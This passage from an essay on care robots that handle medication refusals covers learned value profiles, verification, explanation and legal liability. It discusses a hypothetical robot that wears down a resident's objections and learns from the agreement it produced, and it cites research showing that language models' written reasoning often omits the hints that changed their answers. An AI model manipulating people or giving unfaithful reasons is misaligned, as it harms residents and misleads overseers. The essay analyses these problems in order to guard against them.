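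Declining capacity sets another limit. Misselhorn intends her robot for people without cognitive impairment, and says they should decide for as long as they are able. Yet the robot is supposed to help them stay at home for as long as possible, so some will probably decline while using it. A robot that keeps learning could mistake confusion for a change of values. For example, a woman who always put health first might begin to refuse her tablets because she thinks they belong to someone else. The robot would treat each refusal as evidence that she now cares more about autonomy, and would become less likely to call for help just as she needed it more.

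Freezing the profile would prevent this, but her old answers may not suit her new life. She may have valued privacy highly when she could manage alone, but now feel frightened whenever the robot leaves the room. The old profile is good evidence of her settled values, but her present fear also matters. The robot can't reliably judge her capacity, so people who know her should review the profile when her capacity is in doubt. In the meantime, the robot should stop using her refusals to update the profile.

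Limits on the robot's own influence may be the hardest to enforce. Nautilus' *How to Build a Trustworthy Robot* (2026) describes a hypothetical companion robot that learns that Sally, 96, resists reminders unless they follow a favourite song. Playing the song first could be considerate, but it could also be a way of getting past her objections, in which case the robot would be learning from agreement it had produced itself.

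This could distort a profile quickly. Suppose the robot starts with a weight of 1 for Sally's autonomy and lowers it by 10% of its current value whenever she gives in to a repeated reminder. If she gives in once a day, the weight falls to about 0.48 after a week (0.9⁷). The robot then has more reason to press her, so she may give in more often. She may be giving in only because she is tired of arguing, not because her values have changed.

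Sharmita Dey, the robotics researcher Nautilus interviewed, wants people to supervise what such robots learn and the data they learn from, though she concedes that this won't prevent every problem. Supervisors could compare a robot's current value profile with the one from training and ask the resident about any large change, at a time when the robot isn't trying to persuade her of anything. Designers could also stop the robot from treating her agreement as evidence of what she values when it follows repeated reminders.

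Even a user's considered answers may reflect outside pressure. Misselhorn notes that some old people feel useless to society and think they don't deserve certain kinds of care. Misselhorn's focus groups could keep this attitude from distorting the list of values, but each user trains her own profile afterwards. A woman who thinks she isn't worth the trouble could teach her robot never to call anyone. The capability approach offers a safeguard because it holds that she has a moral claim to health and bodily integrity, however little she asks for. Designers could make the robot always offer a minimum of help, whatever her profile, and leave her free to refuse it.

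## What each design costs to compute and to check

Each design requires four kinds of work. People have to build the robot's priorities, the robot has to predict the results of its actions and choose between them, and someone has to check its behavior. For example, if designers decide that a robot must always offer a minimum of help, whatever a resident's profile contains, someone has to confirm that it will. The designs that score duties differ little in how much work predicting and choosing take, but a great deal in how much building and checking take.

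### Choosing an action and foreseeing its effects

Choosing an action takes very little computation. *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* (Stenseke, 2023) examines how many steps a computer needs to make a moral decision and how fast that number grows with the size of the problem. If the robot already knows how good each outcome is, the number of steps is roughly the number of actions multiplied by the number of values that count. With six actions and seven duties, a weighted sum needs 42 multiplications and some additions. The Nao robot's principle needs more steps because the program compares every action with every other under ten clauses, but at most this takes 2,100 comparisons (6 × 5 × 10 × 7).

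A robot needs far more computation to choose a whole plan than to choose its next action. Stenseke illustrates this with a salad bar. If the tastiness of each ingredient added up, you could make the best salad in one pass by taking everything you liked. But sun-dried tomatoes and pineapple may be good separately and awful together, so you can be sure of the best salad only if you check every combination. Thirty ingredients allow over a billion combinations, which would take 34 years to check at one per second.

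A robot with ten possible errands has 1,023 ways to choose which ones to do. If their order matters, as it does when a pill has to be taken after a meal, there are 9,864,100 possible plans. With twenty errands, there are more than six quintillion ordered plans.

Kagan and Keeling objected to adding duties together on philosophical grounds. Giving up addition requires little extra computation when the robot evaluates a single action, since MedEthEx's clauses don't add duties and run about as fast as a sum. It requires enormously more when the value of one action depends on which others the robot performs. A designer can therefore let duties interact fairly freely within an action, but should keep the robot's plans short.

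Foreseeing consequences is harder because the robot has to estimate probabilities. It can do this with a Bayesian network, a common tool that maps which facts affect the chances of which others. For example, whether a missed heart tablet puts a resident in hospital may depend on her other drugs, her kidneys and how much she has drunk, which also affect one another. Stenseke reports that calculating exact probabilities in such networks is "NP-hard" in general, which means that no known method has a running time that stays manageable for all networks as they grow. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists. Approximating the probabilities is also NP-hard in general.

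The amount of computation depends heavily on the shape of the network. If 30 yes-or-no facts form a chain, in which each depends only on the one before, the calculation takes about 120 steps (30 × 2²), while trying every combination would take over a billion. A fast approximate method exists for networks that contain no probabilities close to zero, but it may not suit a care robot, because a small chance of a stroke is often the main reason to worry about a missed tablet.

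Planning ahead is even harder when the robot can't observe everything that matters, such as whether the resident is in pain. Computer scientists believe that finding the best plan over a limited period is then harder than solving NP-complete problems. If the period has no limit, the problem is undecidable, which means no program could solve every case.

Stenseke concludes that perfect moral machines are impossible, but his results concern worst cases, and he points out that small problems can remain manageable. Nurses also decide whether to phone a doctor without calculating exact probabilities. The results also give no reason to prefer one design over another, since a weight, a learned clause and a written rule about harm all need an estimate of the harm.

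The Nao robot avoids most of this work because the project's ethicist scored the example situations in advance. Stenseke similarly argues that rules in general are quick to follow only because somebody did the slow thinking earlier or because everyone assumes they are good.

### How many verdicts a rule needs

A learned rule must cover every combination of duty differences that the robot might meet. In GenEth's medication example, the scales for harm, autonomy and interaction run from −1 to 1, so each difference has five possible values, from −2 to 2. Benefit runs from −2 to 2, so its difference has nine possible values, giving 5 × 5 × 5 × 9 = 1,125 combinations. With seven duties, each scored from −2 to 2, there are 9⁷, or about 4.8 million.

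Swapping the two actions reverses all the differences, so one verdict settles two combinations. The table is based on the assumptions that an ethicist needs five minutes for a verdict and that a computer checks a million combinations a second.

| | GenEth's four duties | Seven duties |
|---|---|---|
| Combinations | 1,125 | 4,782,969 |
| Verdicts needed to cover them all | 562 | 2,391,484 |
| Ethicist's time | 47 hours | 199,000 hours |
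| Computer's time | about 0.001 seconds | about 5 seconds |

The computer could run through the seven-duty combinations in moments, but the ethicist would need more than a century of full-time work to judge them, so expert time is the scarce resource.

Nobody has to judge every combination if doing better on a duty never counts against an action. GenEth's first verdict was that the robot should notify the overseer when a missed tablet will cause harm, even though the patient objects. Under that assumption, notifying must also be right when the benefit is greater or the patient objects less. Together with the swapped versions, that one verdict settles 150 of the 1,125 combinations. All four of GenEth's verdicts settle 326, or 29%. The learned clauses decide many more, but those extra decisions are guesses that don't follow from the verdicts.

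A formula that Stenseke discusses gives a rough idea of how many verdicts would make such guesses reliable:

n = (1/ε) × ln(H/δ)

Here n is the number of training cases, H is the number of rules the program could learn, ε is the error rate people will tolerate, and δ is the chance they accept of exceeding that rate. Suppose the rule has up to four clauses, each with a minimum for every duty, and ε and δ are both 5%. With GenEth's four duties there are at most 1,125⁴ such rules, and the formula gives 622 cases. With seven duties it gives 1,290, about twice as many, although there are more than 4,000 times as many combinations of minimums for each clause.

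The formula doesn't help with four duties, because judging every combination would take only 562 verdicts. With seven, it reduces a century of work to about 108 hours. But its guarantee holds only if the cases are drawn at random from those the robot will meet, and an ethicist using GenEth picks cases that seem instructive. Four well-chosen cases may teach the program more than forty random ones, but without that guarantee.

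The formula also holds only if a rule of the chosen form can fit the verdicts. If seven duties interact in a way that needs ten clauses, the figure rises to 3,136 cases. Some assumption about structure is unavoidable because, by the "no free lunch" theorems Stenseke cites, no learning method does better than any other when averaged over every possible pattern of answers. In ethics, that assumption is partly a moral one, so somebody has to defend it.

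Five minutes per verdict is probably too low an estimate. Anderson and Anderson describe working out the relevant features, the duties and how to weigh them as "a complex process", and they want a consensus of ethicists. Even at five minutes per verdict, five people judging each of the 1,290 cases would spend about 540 hours in total before discussing any disagreements. A fixed-weight design needs only seven numbers, which takes much less work unless each number has to be justified with a good argument.

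### Proving what a robot will choose

Testing tries a robot in some situations, while formal verification proves mathematically that a model of the system meets a precisely stated requirement. In model checking, the most popular form, a program searches every state the model can reach for one that breaks the requirement. For a care robot, the requirement might be that whenever it believes a resident has refused a dangerous dose, it warns her or notifies someone.

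The Nao robot's ten true-or-false perceptions allow at most 1,024 situations, so a computer could rank the six actions in all of them almost instantly. This would show whether any situation produces a circle of preferences like the one among P, Q and R.

*Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (Dennis, Fisher and Winfield, 2015) applied model checking to a "consequence engine", a component that predicts the outcomes of a robot's options and selects the most ethical option. *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2016) verified a program with explicit beliefs, goals and plans that follows an ethical policy supplied by people. It proved that the program chooses the most ethical plan available "to the best of its beliefs". The proof takes the policy, plans and beliefs as given, so a program that mistakenly believes a heart tablet is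 for hay fever can leave the resident alone without violating the proven property.

Bremner, Dennis and colleagues (2019), in *On Proactive, Transparent and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots*, took the method to physical robots. One robot played a human walking among a few objects, some of them dangerous, and another had to keep it safe. When the second robot predicted that the "human" was heading for danger, it worked as follows:

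- a planner picked three points where the robot could block the way;
- a simulation predicted how each option would turn out;
- a decision module compared the options under Asimov's laws in order of priority, with two further rules about waiting time and walking distance;
- a recorder logged the situation and the decision.

Bremner and colleagues chose Asimov's laws because the laws are simple and well known, not because they thought robots should follow them. After experiments with real robots, they used a model checker to verify that the decision module obeys the laws. They describe the controller as the first of its kind with formally verified ethical reasoning.

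An earlier version combined the predictions into one score. Bremner and colleagues dropped the combined score partly because arbitrary numbers can create a huge or even infinite number of states for a model checker to search. This is a real problem for distances in a room, but a much smaller one for duties scored on a five-point scale, which have a limited number of possible totals.

The decision module's comparisons must also never form a cycle, with A ranked above B, B above C, and C above A. If they did, the program would have no best option to choose. In a supplement, Bremner and colleagues give informal proofs that their comparisons don't form cycles, provided that distances behave normally.

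None of this proves that the human will be safe. The robot assumes that people walk in a straight line towards an object and don't know which objects are dangerous. If a resident turns back for her glasses, the robot may block the wrong path even though the proof is correct. Bremner and colleagues accept this limit. They argue that in an unpredictable world, people can't prove that a robot always does the right thing, only that it acts for the right reasons.

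Checking that the rules themselves are right is a separate task, usually called validation. *A Fuzzy Approach to the Specification, Verification and Validation of Risk-Based Ethical Decision Making Models* (2025) covers both tasks and represents ethical decision models as Petri nets, diagrams in which tokens move between points according to fixed rules. Validation can be slow with a physical robot. *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* (2020) describes another experiment, in which a robot followed Asimov's laws, and says that finding out whether the robot's ethical sense was correct takes "expensive and careful experimentation".

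### Fixed weights and frozen rules

A weighted sum is the easiest design to prove things about. Every action gets one total, so the robot can't prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. Other properties can be proved with a line of arithmetic. With Pontier and Hoorn's weights, a difference in benefit can add at most 1.04 (2 × 0.52) to an action's lead over another, and a difference in harm can add at most 1.48 (2 × 0.74), so benefit alone can never outweigh the largest difference in harm.

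A learned rule is almost as easy to check once people stop the robot from changing it. The published clauses of GenEth's final medication principle are enough to test all 1,125 combinations. The result is rather poor, because the principle makes each action preferable to the other in 343 of the 562 pairs of mirror-image combinations. These pairs exclude the one combination in which the actions tie on every duty.

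Many of these combinations would rarely arise. In GenEth's examples, notifying and not notifying always had opposite scores, which allows only 67 pairs, and the principle contradicts itself in 25 of those. In one quite ordinary case among the 25, a tablet offers a small benefit and no other duty is involved, yet the principle doesn't favour notifying over doing nothing.

Checking for circular preferences among three actions takes longer, because the computer has to consider three sets of scores at once. GenEth's four duties allow 418,399 combinations, which a computer checking a million per second would finish in less than half a second. Seven duties scored from −2 to 2 allow about 3.1 trillion, which would take 36 days at that rate. A more efficient method would be faster, and checking only the situations that the robot can perceive would often be faster still.

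### Rechecking after a new duty

In GenEth's medication example, the program had three duties (harm, benefit and autonomy) until the silent patient led the ethicist to add a fourth, interaction. This raised the number of combinations to check from 225 to 1,125.

The new principle still gives the right answer in the earlier training cases. It also agrees with the old one in all 225 combinations where the actions are equal on interaction, so nobody needs to judge those combinations again. In them, the new clause (Δinteraction ≥ 1) can't apply and the new limit in the last clause (Δinteraction ≥ −1) is always met, which leaves only the old principle.

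The problem is in the other 900. Under the old principle, an action that trailed by 2 on harm could be preferable only if it led by at least 3 on benefit, but under the new one, a lead of 1 on interaction is enough.

Suppose a resident feels faint, and the robot can either fetch a nurse or stay and keep her company. Fetching the nurse scores 1 on harm and −1 on interaction, staying scores −1 on harm and 1 on interaction, and the other duties don't differ. Under the old principle, the robot fetches the nurse. Under the new one, the added duty produces a tie, because fetching the nurse is preferable on harm and staying is preferable on interaction.

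An ethicist would presumably say that the robot should fetch the nurse. One change that fits her verdict and the four earlier ones is to let interaction decide only when the action doesn't trail by 2 on harm:

Δinteraction ≥ 1 and Δharm ≥ −1

Running all 1,125 combinations again shows that this removes 70 of the 343 contradictions. The computer finds the other 273 in a fraction of a second, but a person has to decide which of them matter. At five minutes each, that would take about 23 hours, or much less if one decision often settles dozens of contradictions.

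A new duty can also have too little effect. In Anderson and Anderson's driving example, the third case added two duties, one of them to prevent imminent harm to people. The existing principle already gave the right answer in that case, so GenEth left it unchanged, and harm to people still had no influence on the choice. For the fourth case, GenEth started again from a principle that allowed everything, and the result included a new limit on harm in an old clause. Anyone who had approved that clause would have had to check it again.

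Longer lists of rules need other tools. *Automated Reasoning for Robot Ethics* (2015) uses a theorem prover, a program that searches for logical proofs, to test whether a large set of rules is consistent and which of several sets guarantees a desired outcome. This would help a care home that kept adding rules, but someone would first have to translate them into logic, and proving them consistent would not show that they were good rules.

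### Rules that keep changing and language models

A proof about a rule may no longer hold once the rule changes. For example, the robot that lowers its weight for Sally's autonomy by 10% whenever she gives in to repeated reminders could start with Pontier and Hoorn's weights. Its designers could then prove on the first day that autonomy counts for more than harm. After she has given in three times, the weight for autonomy has fallen from 1 to 0.729 while the weight for harm is still 0.74, so harm now counts for more.

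The designers could instead prove that the robot's learning program can never lower the weight for autonomy below 0.75, which would keep autonomy ahead of harm however often Sally gives in. This is easy to prove because the learning rule is one line long. For more complicated learning, *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) predicts that both testing and formal verification will reach their limits, especially where a system learns new ethical principles. It also describes complete verification of a complex system as unrealistic.

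*Formal Raising* (2026) proposes ethical verification throughout an AI's development, with priorities that people can configure. This is better suited than a single final inspection to a system that keeps learning. It could catch the reversal in Sally's weights on the day it happened, but only if somebody had specified that autonomy must keep the higher weight.

A language model's judgment is the hardest to verify because its input is sentences instead of a short list of scores. Twenty words from a vocabulary of 10,000 can form 10⁸⁰ different strings. Most are nonsense, but those a resident might say are still far too many to test, and no simple rule connects her words to the model's answer.

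Designers can still test a sample. If a robot handles 300 randomly chosen refusals without a mistake, they can be 95% confident that it would get fewer than about 1% of similar refusals wrong. Lowering that limit to one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 error-free tests. Designers would also have to repeat the tests after every update to the model, and residents may say things that nobody thought to include in the tests.

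Another option is to check the robot's behaviour while it works. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026) cites examples of this runtime verification in autonomous grasping and in a robotics competition. A monitor checks only whether the robot's action breaks a stated rule, so it doesn't require access to the model's reasoning. The guard that Jahn and colleagues place around an AI agent has a similar role.

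People can prove useful things about a simple guard. Suppose it lets the robot do only four things after a resident refuses a tablet: accept the refusal, remind her later, warn her, or notify a nurse. As long as the guard controls everything the robot does, the robot will never force the tablet into her mouth, whatever the language model proposes. It is much harder to guarantee that the robot will notify the nurse whenever a refusal is dangerous, because the guard would have to detect the danger and may rely on the same language model to do so.

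## Explaining a decision and answering for it

A guard can limit what a robot does after a refusal, but it doesn't tell a resident why a nurse has just walked into her room. A good explanation reports what caused the robot's choice and also justifies it. "Notifying scored 0.76" may be true and still give her no reason to accept the decision. "I was worried about your heart" gives her a good reason, but it is false if the robot called the nurse because it misheard her.

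### One call to the nurse

Suppose a resident refuses her heart tablet because she wrongly believes she has already taken it, and the robot notifies the nurse.

With Pontier and Hoorn's fixed weights, a robot can explain its decision by showing a sum. If the designers treat notifying the nurse as a way of challenging the refusal, the scores are the same as in Pontier and Hoorn's example of the frightened patient. Notifying then totals 0.76 (−0.5 + 0.74 + 0.52), and accepting the refusal totals −0.76. Given the scores, these totals alone determine the choice, and anyone can check them on paper.

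It does less well as a justification, because Pontier and Hoorn never say why non-maleficence should weigh 0.74. But this decision can be defended without defending that figure. The robot notifies the nurse whenever the weights of non-maleficence and beneficence add up to more than half the weight of autonomy, and here they add up to 1.26 against 0.5. Even if non-maleficence had no weight, the robot would still notify the nurse, by 0.52 to 0.5. A daughter who objects can therefore argue about a question she understands, which is whether harm and lost benefit together should count for that much against her mother's wishes.

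A family can't tell from the totals alone whether a decision depends on a single weight, as it did in the facial surgery case. A better explanation would include how much each weight could change before the robot chose differently.

A robot with a learned principle can instead explain a decision by citing a clause and the cases that produced it. Under GenEth's final medication principle, the robot notifies the nurse because notifying leads the alternative by 2 on preventing harm, and one clause requires a lead of at least 1. That clause comes from two training cases. The ethicist said to notify in the case where missing the dose would cause harm. In the other, the tablet was mild and she said not to notify, which raised the minimum to 1. Anderson and Anderson insist that the principle be available to justify what the machine does, and that the agreed cases behind each clause be open to examination.

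This justifies the decision by comparison, much as a court cites precedent. The daughter knows which cases the robot compared her mother's with, so she can reply that her mother's is different. But the explanation has to include every clause that applies. If the tablet also relieves severe symptoms, the clause about large benefits applies too, and either clause alone would have been enough. A robot that cited only the clause about harm would give the false impression that the decision would change if the harm were smaller.

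Some of what a system learns from cases can't be traced like this. METHAD's makers could print all 54 of its connection weights, which together account for every recommendation. But each weight has its value only because the whole set of weights fitted the training cases fairly well, so a family couldn't pick out a particular case to dispute.

A robot that uses a language model gives the most readable explanation, such as "You told me you had already taken your heart tablet, but the record shows that you haven't, and my rules put safety first." This is an excellent justification if it is true. But the model produces this explanation the same way it produces any other sentence, so it may not describe what led to the choice.

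### Do stated reasons report the real ones?

Researchers have tested this by adding something that could change a model's answer and checking whether the model's written reasoning mentions it. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) at the AI company Anthropic gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured one of the answers. In the cases where the hint changed the answer, the reasoning written beforehand mentioned the hint 25% of the time for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek R1.

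A nurse's note could have the same effect as the professor's remark. If "Mrs Hale is being difficult again" leads the model to call for help, its explanation may mention only her heart and not the note.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported a more encouraging result in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025). "CoT" stands for chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out. When METR used hints that were too complicated for the models to exploit without working through them in writing, the reasoning nearly always revealed the hints. Written reasoning therefore seems more reliable when the model needs it to reach the answer, but deciding whether to report a refused tablet is usually simple enough for a model to do without writing anything down. The first experiment's percentages shouldn't be applied to a robot sold today, because newer models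 have replaced the ones it tested, but a manufacturer could run the same kind of test on its own model.

Designers can test the robot's explanation by changing the fact it cites and rerunning the decision. If the robot says it called because the tablet was for her heart, they can substitute a hay fever tablet. If the robot still calls, the tablet being for her heart wasn't necessary for the decision. This test takes many runs and doesn't identify the real cause, but it can expose a false explanation.

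| Design | Explanation of the call | Does it report the cause? | Does it justify the choice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed weights | the weighted totals | yes, given the scores | only if someone can defend the weights that mattered |
| Learned clauses | the clauses that applied and the cases behind them | yes, given the scores | yes, if the case resembles the training cases |
| Learned network weights | a long list of numbers | yes, but few people could follow it | hardly |
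| Language model | reasons in ordinary English | uncertain | often, if the reasons are the real ones |

The words "given the scores" matter in the first two rows because the scores can be wrong. If the robot misheard "in a minute" as a refusal, even an accurate account of the weighing would mislead the resident. An explanation should therefore begin with what the robot perceived, since the resident is often the best person to correct it.

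### Reasons recorded during the decision

A robot could avoid inventing reasons after a decision by using reasons to make the decision. Baum, Hermanns and Speith (2019) propose this for a medical care robot in *Towards a Framework Combining Machine Ethics and Machine Explainability*. They think people need explanations even from a machine that behaves well, because without them people have no justified basis for trusting it. Explanations also help to distinguish misconduct from malfunction. They cite the Volkswagen diesel scandal, which showed that even experts can struggle to understand what a complex system is doing.

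The imaginary robot looks after up to three hospital patients in separate rooms and has to return to a charging station before its battery runs out. A patient might request a glass of water or resuscitation. The robot doesn't learn which, because patients who could mark their requests as urgent might always do so. It knows only how likely each kind of task is, and it must either answer the request or recharge.

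An ordinary planning program would choose the action with the highest expected value. Baum and colleagues object with a case in which the robot is beside a patient who needs resuscitation. It has enough power to help him but not to return to its charger afterwards. If other emergencies are likely later, the program may calculate that the robot should leave. Some ethicists would call that wrong, and even those who wouldn't might admit that nobody would trust a robot after seeing it leave. The robot therefore needs explicit principles, such as one requiring it to answer high-priority requests.

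But it can't simply apply that principle, because it doesn't know the priority. It instead goes through these steps:

1. It considers every task the request might involve, and every principle that would apply to that task. Each combination gives it a reason for an option.
2. It multiplies the probability of the task by the importance of the principle to get the strength of the reason.
3. It adds up the reasons for each option, adds the option's expected usefulness, and takes the option with the highest total.

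The robot stores the whole structure, so making the decision also produces the explanation. Someone with the same principles and probabilities could work out the result independently.

A calculation with invented numbers shows what people could learn from such an explanation. Suppose the battery is low, there is a 5% chance that the request is an emergency, and answering and recharging are otherwise equally useful. The principle about emergencies has an importance of 10, and the principle that the robot should recharge before minor tasks has an importance of 1. Multiplying each importance by the chance that its principle applies gives a strength of 0.5 (0.05 × 10) for answering and 0.95 (0.95 × 1) for recharging, so the robot goes to its charger. It would answer only if the emergency principle were more than 19 times as important as the recharging principle.

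"You probably only wanted some water" would then be a completely accurate account of the decision, but a terrible thing to tell the family of a patient whose heart had stopped. The record explains the decision, but whoever chose the number 10 has to answer for it.

Baum and colleagues accept that nobody could prove that such a robot will always attempt a rescue. They describe its behaviour as always "justifiable" though perhaps not verifiably ethical, which seems generous given that people can dispute how important a principle is. Designers could give a principle infinite importance, but the robot would then answer every request that might conceivably be an emergency, and it could run out of power while fetching water. Where the danger is great, Baum and colleagues want firmer guarantees than their own approach provides.

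They also foresee the language model's problem. If the part of a system that makes decisions is a black box, people might still construct arguments for its choices afterwards, but those arguments could be rationalisations that don't reflect its real reasoning. They leave open, even for their own robot, how to turn a graph of arguments into something a patient would find useful.

The roboticist Alan Winfield, who wrote a reply published alongside Anderson and Anderson's, suggests that an elderly person should be able to ask her robot why it just did something and get an answer in plain language. He also suggests that a robot that makes moral decisions should be able to tell her what it would do if she fell or forgot her medicine. A program that uses weights or clauses can answer by running the imagined case and reporting the result. A language model can only describe what it would do, and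 it may do something else when the time comes.

Winfield doubts that the robot's ethics would make the resident trust it. He thinks trust will grow if the robot keeps doing what she expects. Erica Neely, a philosopher who contributed to the same replies, adds that we trust other people although they are neither transparent nor perfectly consistent. That is true, but a resident can complain about a nurse to the nurse's manager, and it has to be just as clear where she should complain about a robot.

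### Who chose the priority?

In *The responsibility gap*, the philosopher Andreas Matthias (2004) argued that for some machines there may be no one who can fairly be held responsible for what they do. He starts from the idea that it is fair to hold people responsible only for what they can control, which requires them to know the relevant facts and be free to choose between alternatives.

With an ordinary machine, the manufacturer passes this control to the user through the operating manual. If you burn down your house with a candle, you are responsible, but if the candle explodes, its manufacturer is. A machine that changes its own rules while in use fits neither case. Matthias imagines a robot dog that tries different ways of walking, learns that galloping saves its battery, and runs into a small child. The parents used it as intended, and the manufacturer didn't program it to gallop.

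The size of the gap depends on how the machine learns. Matthias points out that people can inspect and correct rules stored as explicit symbols, but can judge a neural network only by its behaviour. With reinforcement learning, some errors are unavoidable because the machine keeps experimenting after it is put to work. The gap hardly arises for a care robot whose learned clauses are fixed before delivery, because its makers can read those clauses before deciding whether to sell the robot.

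Matthias's robot dog isn't entirely beyond human control. The manufacturer could have predicted that a machine experimenting with its gait in a family home might hit someone, though not that it would gallop. People are often responsible for a kind of accident they should have expected, even if they couldn't have predicted the details. Matthias allows in a note that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling a learning machine without properly warning of its dangers.

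Suppose, then, that a care robot accepts a refusal that it should have reported, and the resident has a stroke.

| Design | Who chose the priority? | Could they have foreseen the harm? |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed weights | the designers who set the weights | yes, by working out the totals for a dangerous refusal |
| Learned clauses | the ethicist who judged the cases, and the designers who approved the result | usually, because a computer can list what the clauses decide |
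| Learned network weights | nobody chose a particular weight, but the team chose the cases and accepted the error rate | the rate of such errors, but not this one |
| Inferred duties | the ethicist who named the features, and whoever decided that there were enough cases | yes for conflicts between known duties, less so for a missing duty |
| Language model with a constitution | the people who wrote the rules, the model's developer, and whoever approved the combination | the rate of such errors, if they tested enough refusals |
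| Profile that learns from the resident | the resident, through a learning rule that the designers chose | the direction in which the profile might drift |

The last row deserves the most suspicion because it lets the manufacturer say that the resident chose her own priorities. That defence is fair if she considered the question calmly and told the robot never to call anyone, but not if the robot lowered the weight of her autonomy because she was tired of arguing and then pressed her to take a tablet that made her ill.

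The table also covers only priorities. If the stroke happened because the robot mistook a heart tablet for a hay fever tablet, the designers of its perception system, or the person who entered the prescription, would be more responsible than the ethicist.

Anderson and Anderson want the blame for a machine's unethical behaviour to fall on the people who designed and built it. They think it is good that machines lack the qualities that would make them morally responsible. *Towards a Principle-Based Healthcare Agent* takes the same position on healthcare robots. This rules out blaming the robot, but "the designers" may include a programmer, an ethicist and a company that supplied a language model. A care home that turns up a robot's "autonomy" setting to reduce calls has also chosen a priority, though it designed nothing, and only the care home can quickly turn the setting back down.

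Several philosophers treat the gap as a practical problem. Formosa and Ryan, in *Making Moral Machines*, compare the owner of an autonomous machine to a dog owner, who can be responsible for what the dog does without fully controlling it. They recommend looking at networks of people who share responsibility, and suggest that regulation can fill any remaining gaps, for example by making manufacturers or owners legally responsible. For self-driving cars, they discuss a compulsory tax or insurance for all users. A similar scheme for care robots would compensate an injured resident, though some families would still want a particular person to be punished.

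*Closing the Responsibility Gap* proposes that when nobody seems to be responsible, responsibility should depend on people's prerequisite control and the personal benefits they expected. Judged by expected benefits, a home that bought robots to save money on night staff would bear more responsibility than one of its nurses. *Can we bridge AI's responsibility gap at will?* examines whether someone could close a gap just by declaring that she takes responsibility. If a manufacturer promised to answer for every refusal its robot handles, families would know whom to approach, but the promise would mean little unless the manufacturer had the money and access to fix the robot.

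*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* goes further and argues that autonomous systems needn't create a responsibility gap, and that a gap wouldn't necessarily be a problem. Matthias himself came to stress power, telling The Irish Times (2023) that closing the gap means tackling companies like Google and Apple, and rich people who can afford to ignore the rules. A family may find it far harder to reach the company that can change a care robot's software than the nurse on duty.

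### Should companies sell such robots at all?

Aimee van Wynsberghe, whose method for designing care robots starts from care ethics, prefers to keep moral decisions with people. In *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents* (2018), she and Scott Robbins reject six common reasons for building "artificial moral agents", meaning robots that reason about moral questions without real-time human input. They call for a moratorium on selling robots said to have this ability.

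They mainly argue that a machine can be in a morally charged situation without having a moral role. A therapy dog in a care home, for example, doesn't need to reason about ethics. Corti, an AI system that listens to emergency calls and estimates the risk of a heart attack, gives its estimate to a human operator, who decides what to do and remains responsible. To stop machines from hurting people, engineers can make them safe, such as by fitting a lift door with a sensor, or restrict where people use them.

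Van Wynsberghe and Robbins also find an inconsistency in the case for moral machines. Supporters say that robots need ethics because nobody can predict what such complex machines will do, but also that ethics will make people trust them. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins ask whether people are supposed to trust the algorithm, its designers or the development process. The algorithm would have to be open to inspection, the designers would need a code of conduct, and the process would need standards and certificates.

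A care robot that worked like Corti would report every refusal and leave the decision to a nurse. That would be sensible where a nurse is always available and residents have agreed to it. But the designers would already have ranked safety above autonomy, and a resident who refused a hay fever tablet would lose her privacy each time.

Formosa and Ryan make a similar reply, using the example of refused medication. A robot designed only for safety might try to make sure a patient always takes her tablets, ignoring her right to refuse them. They think safe design isn't enough where doing nothing allows harm, where one person's safety competes with another's, or where safety conflicts with a value such as autonomy. Even then, they would let a machine decide only if passing the decision to a person is impossible, too slow or otherwise inappropriate. Fabio Fossa, who also replied to the critique,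 imagines a weak but clear-headed patient who decides to stop eating. Many people would say it was wrong for a robot to keep feeding her, even if it was perfectly safe and never hurt her.

Van Wynsberghe and Robbins could answer that people should settle such conflicts beforehand and give the robot simple instructions. Alejandro Rosas, who also contributed to the replies, thinks this would be enough for healthcare robots with a limited range of tasks. Programmers would use moral principles to write rules of the form "if these are the facts, do this", and the robot would need only the rules.

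The Nao robot's makers could work out its choice in each of the 1,024 situations it might perceive, store the answers in a list and delete the principle that produced them. The robot would behave exactly as before, and the same people would be responsible for its choices, but it would no longer be reasoning about ethics. The explanation for its choices would also be lost, because the list would record that the robot warns a patient in situation 612 but not why. For a robot this simple, the best argument for explicit moral reasoning is therefore that people can examine it.

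A moratorium would also be easy to avoid. It applies to robots that *claim* to have ethical reasoning skills, so a company could sell the same machine as a "medication assistant" without mentioning ethics. Winfield thought the plea for a moratorium premature in 2019, because only a few laboratory prototypes existed and nobody had begun to develop them commercially. But he wanted any practical version to face public consultation and stricter oversight than other robots.

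Critics worry that people who hand their moral decisions to machines may lose the ability to make them well. This worry, known as moral deskilling, is harder to answer, and Formosa and Ryan agree that it is a reason for caution in care work. Deskilling also affects accountability, because a nurse who no longer judges refusals herself may not notice when the robot starts judging them badly.

### What the law requires of a robot that learns

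The EU's Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) makes manufacturers liable for damage from defective products without proof that they were careless, so the injured person doesn't have to find out who chose the priority. The directive treats software as a product and applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. Older robots remain under the 1985 rules.

The directive covers cases like Matthias's robot dog fairly directly. A court deciding whether a product is defective must consider the effect of any ability the product has to keep learning after release. The recitals, which explain the purpose of the law, add that a manufacturer whose product can develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm that behaviour causes. A manufacturer can normally escape liability if the defect probably didn't exist when it released the product. It loses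 this defence if the defect comes from software or updates within its control, or from its failure to supply an update needed for safety.

A manufacturer may still avoid liability, for example if scientific and technical knowledge didn't allow anyone to discover the defect while the product was under the manufacturer's control. Member states can restrict this defence, and it would be difficult to use when the defect is in clauses that a computer could have checked in a second.

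The directive also gives manufacturers a reason to keep good records. A court can order a manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence if the claim is plausible. If the manufacturer doesn't comply, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court can also presume a defect when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant has shown that a defect is likely. A log of perceptions, scores and clauses could therefore protect a manufacturer whose robot worked properly. A language model's stated reasons would be weaker evidence, because an expert witness could question whether they caused the decision.

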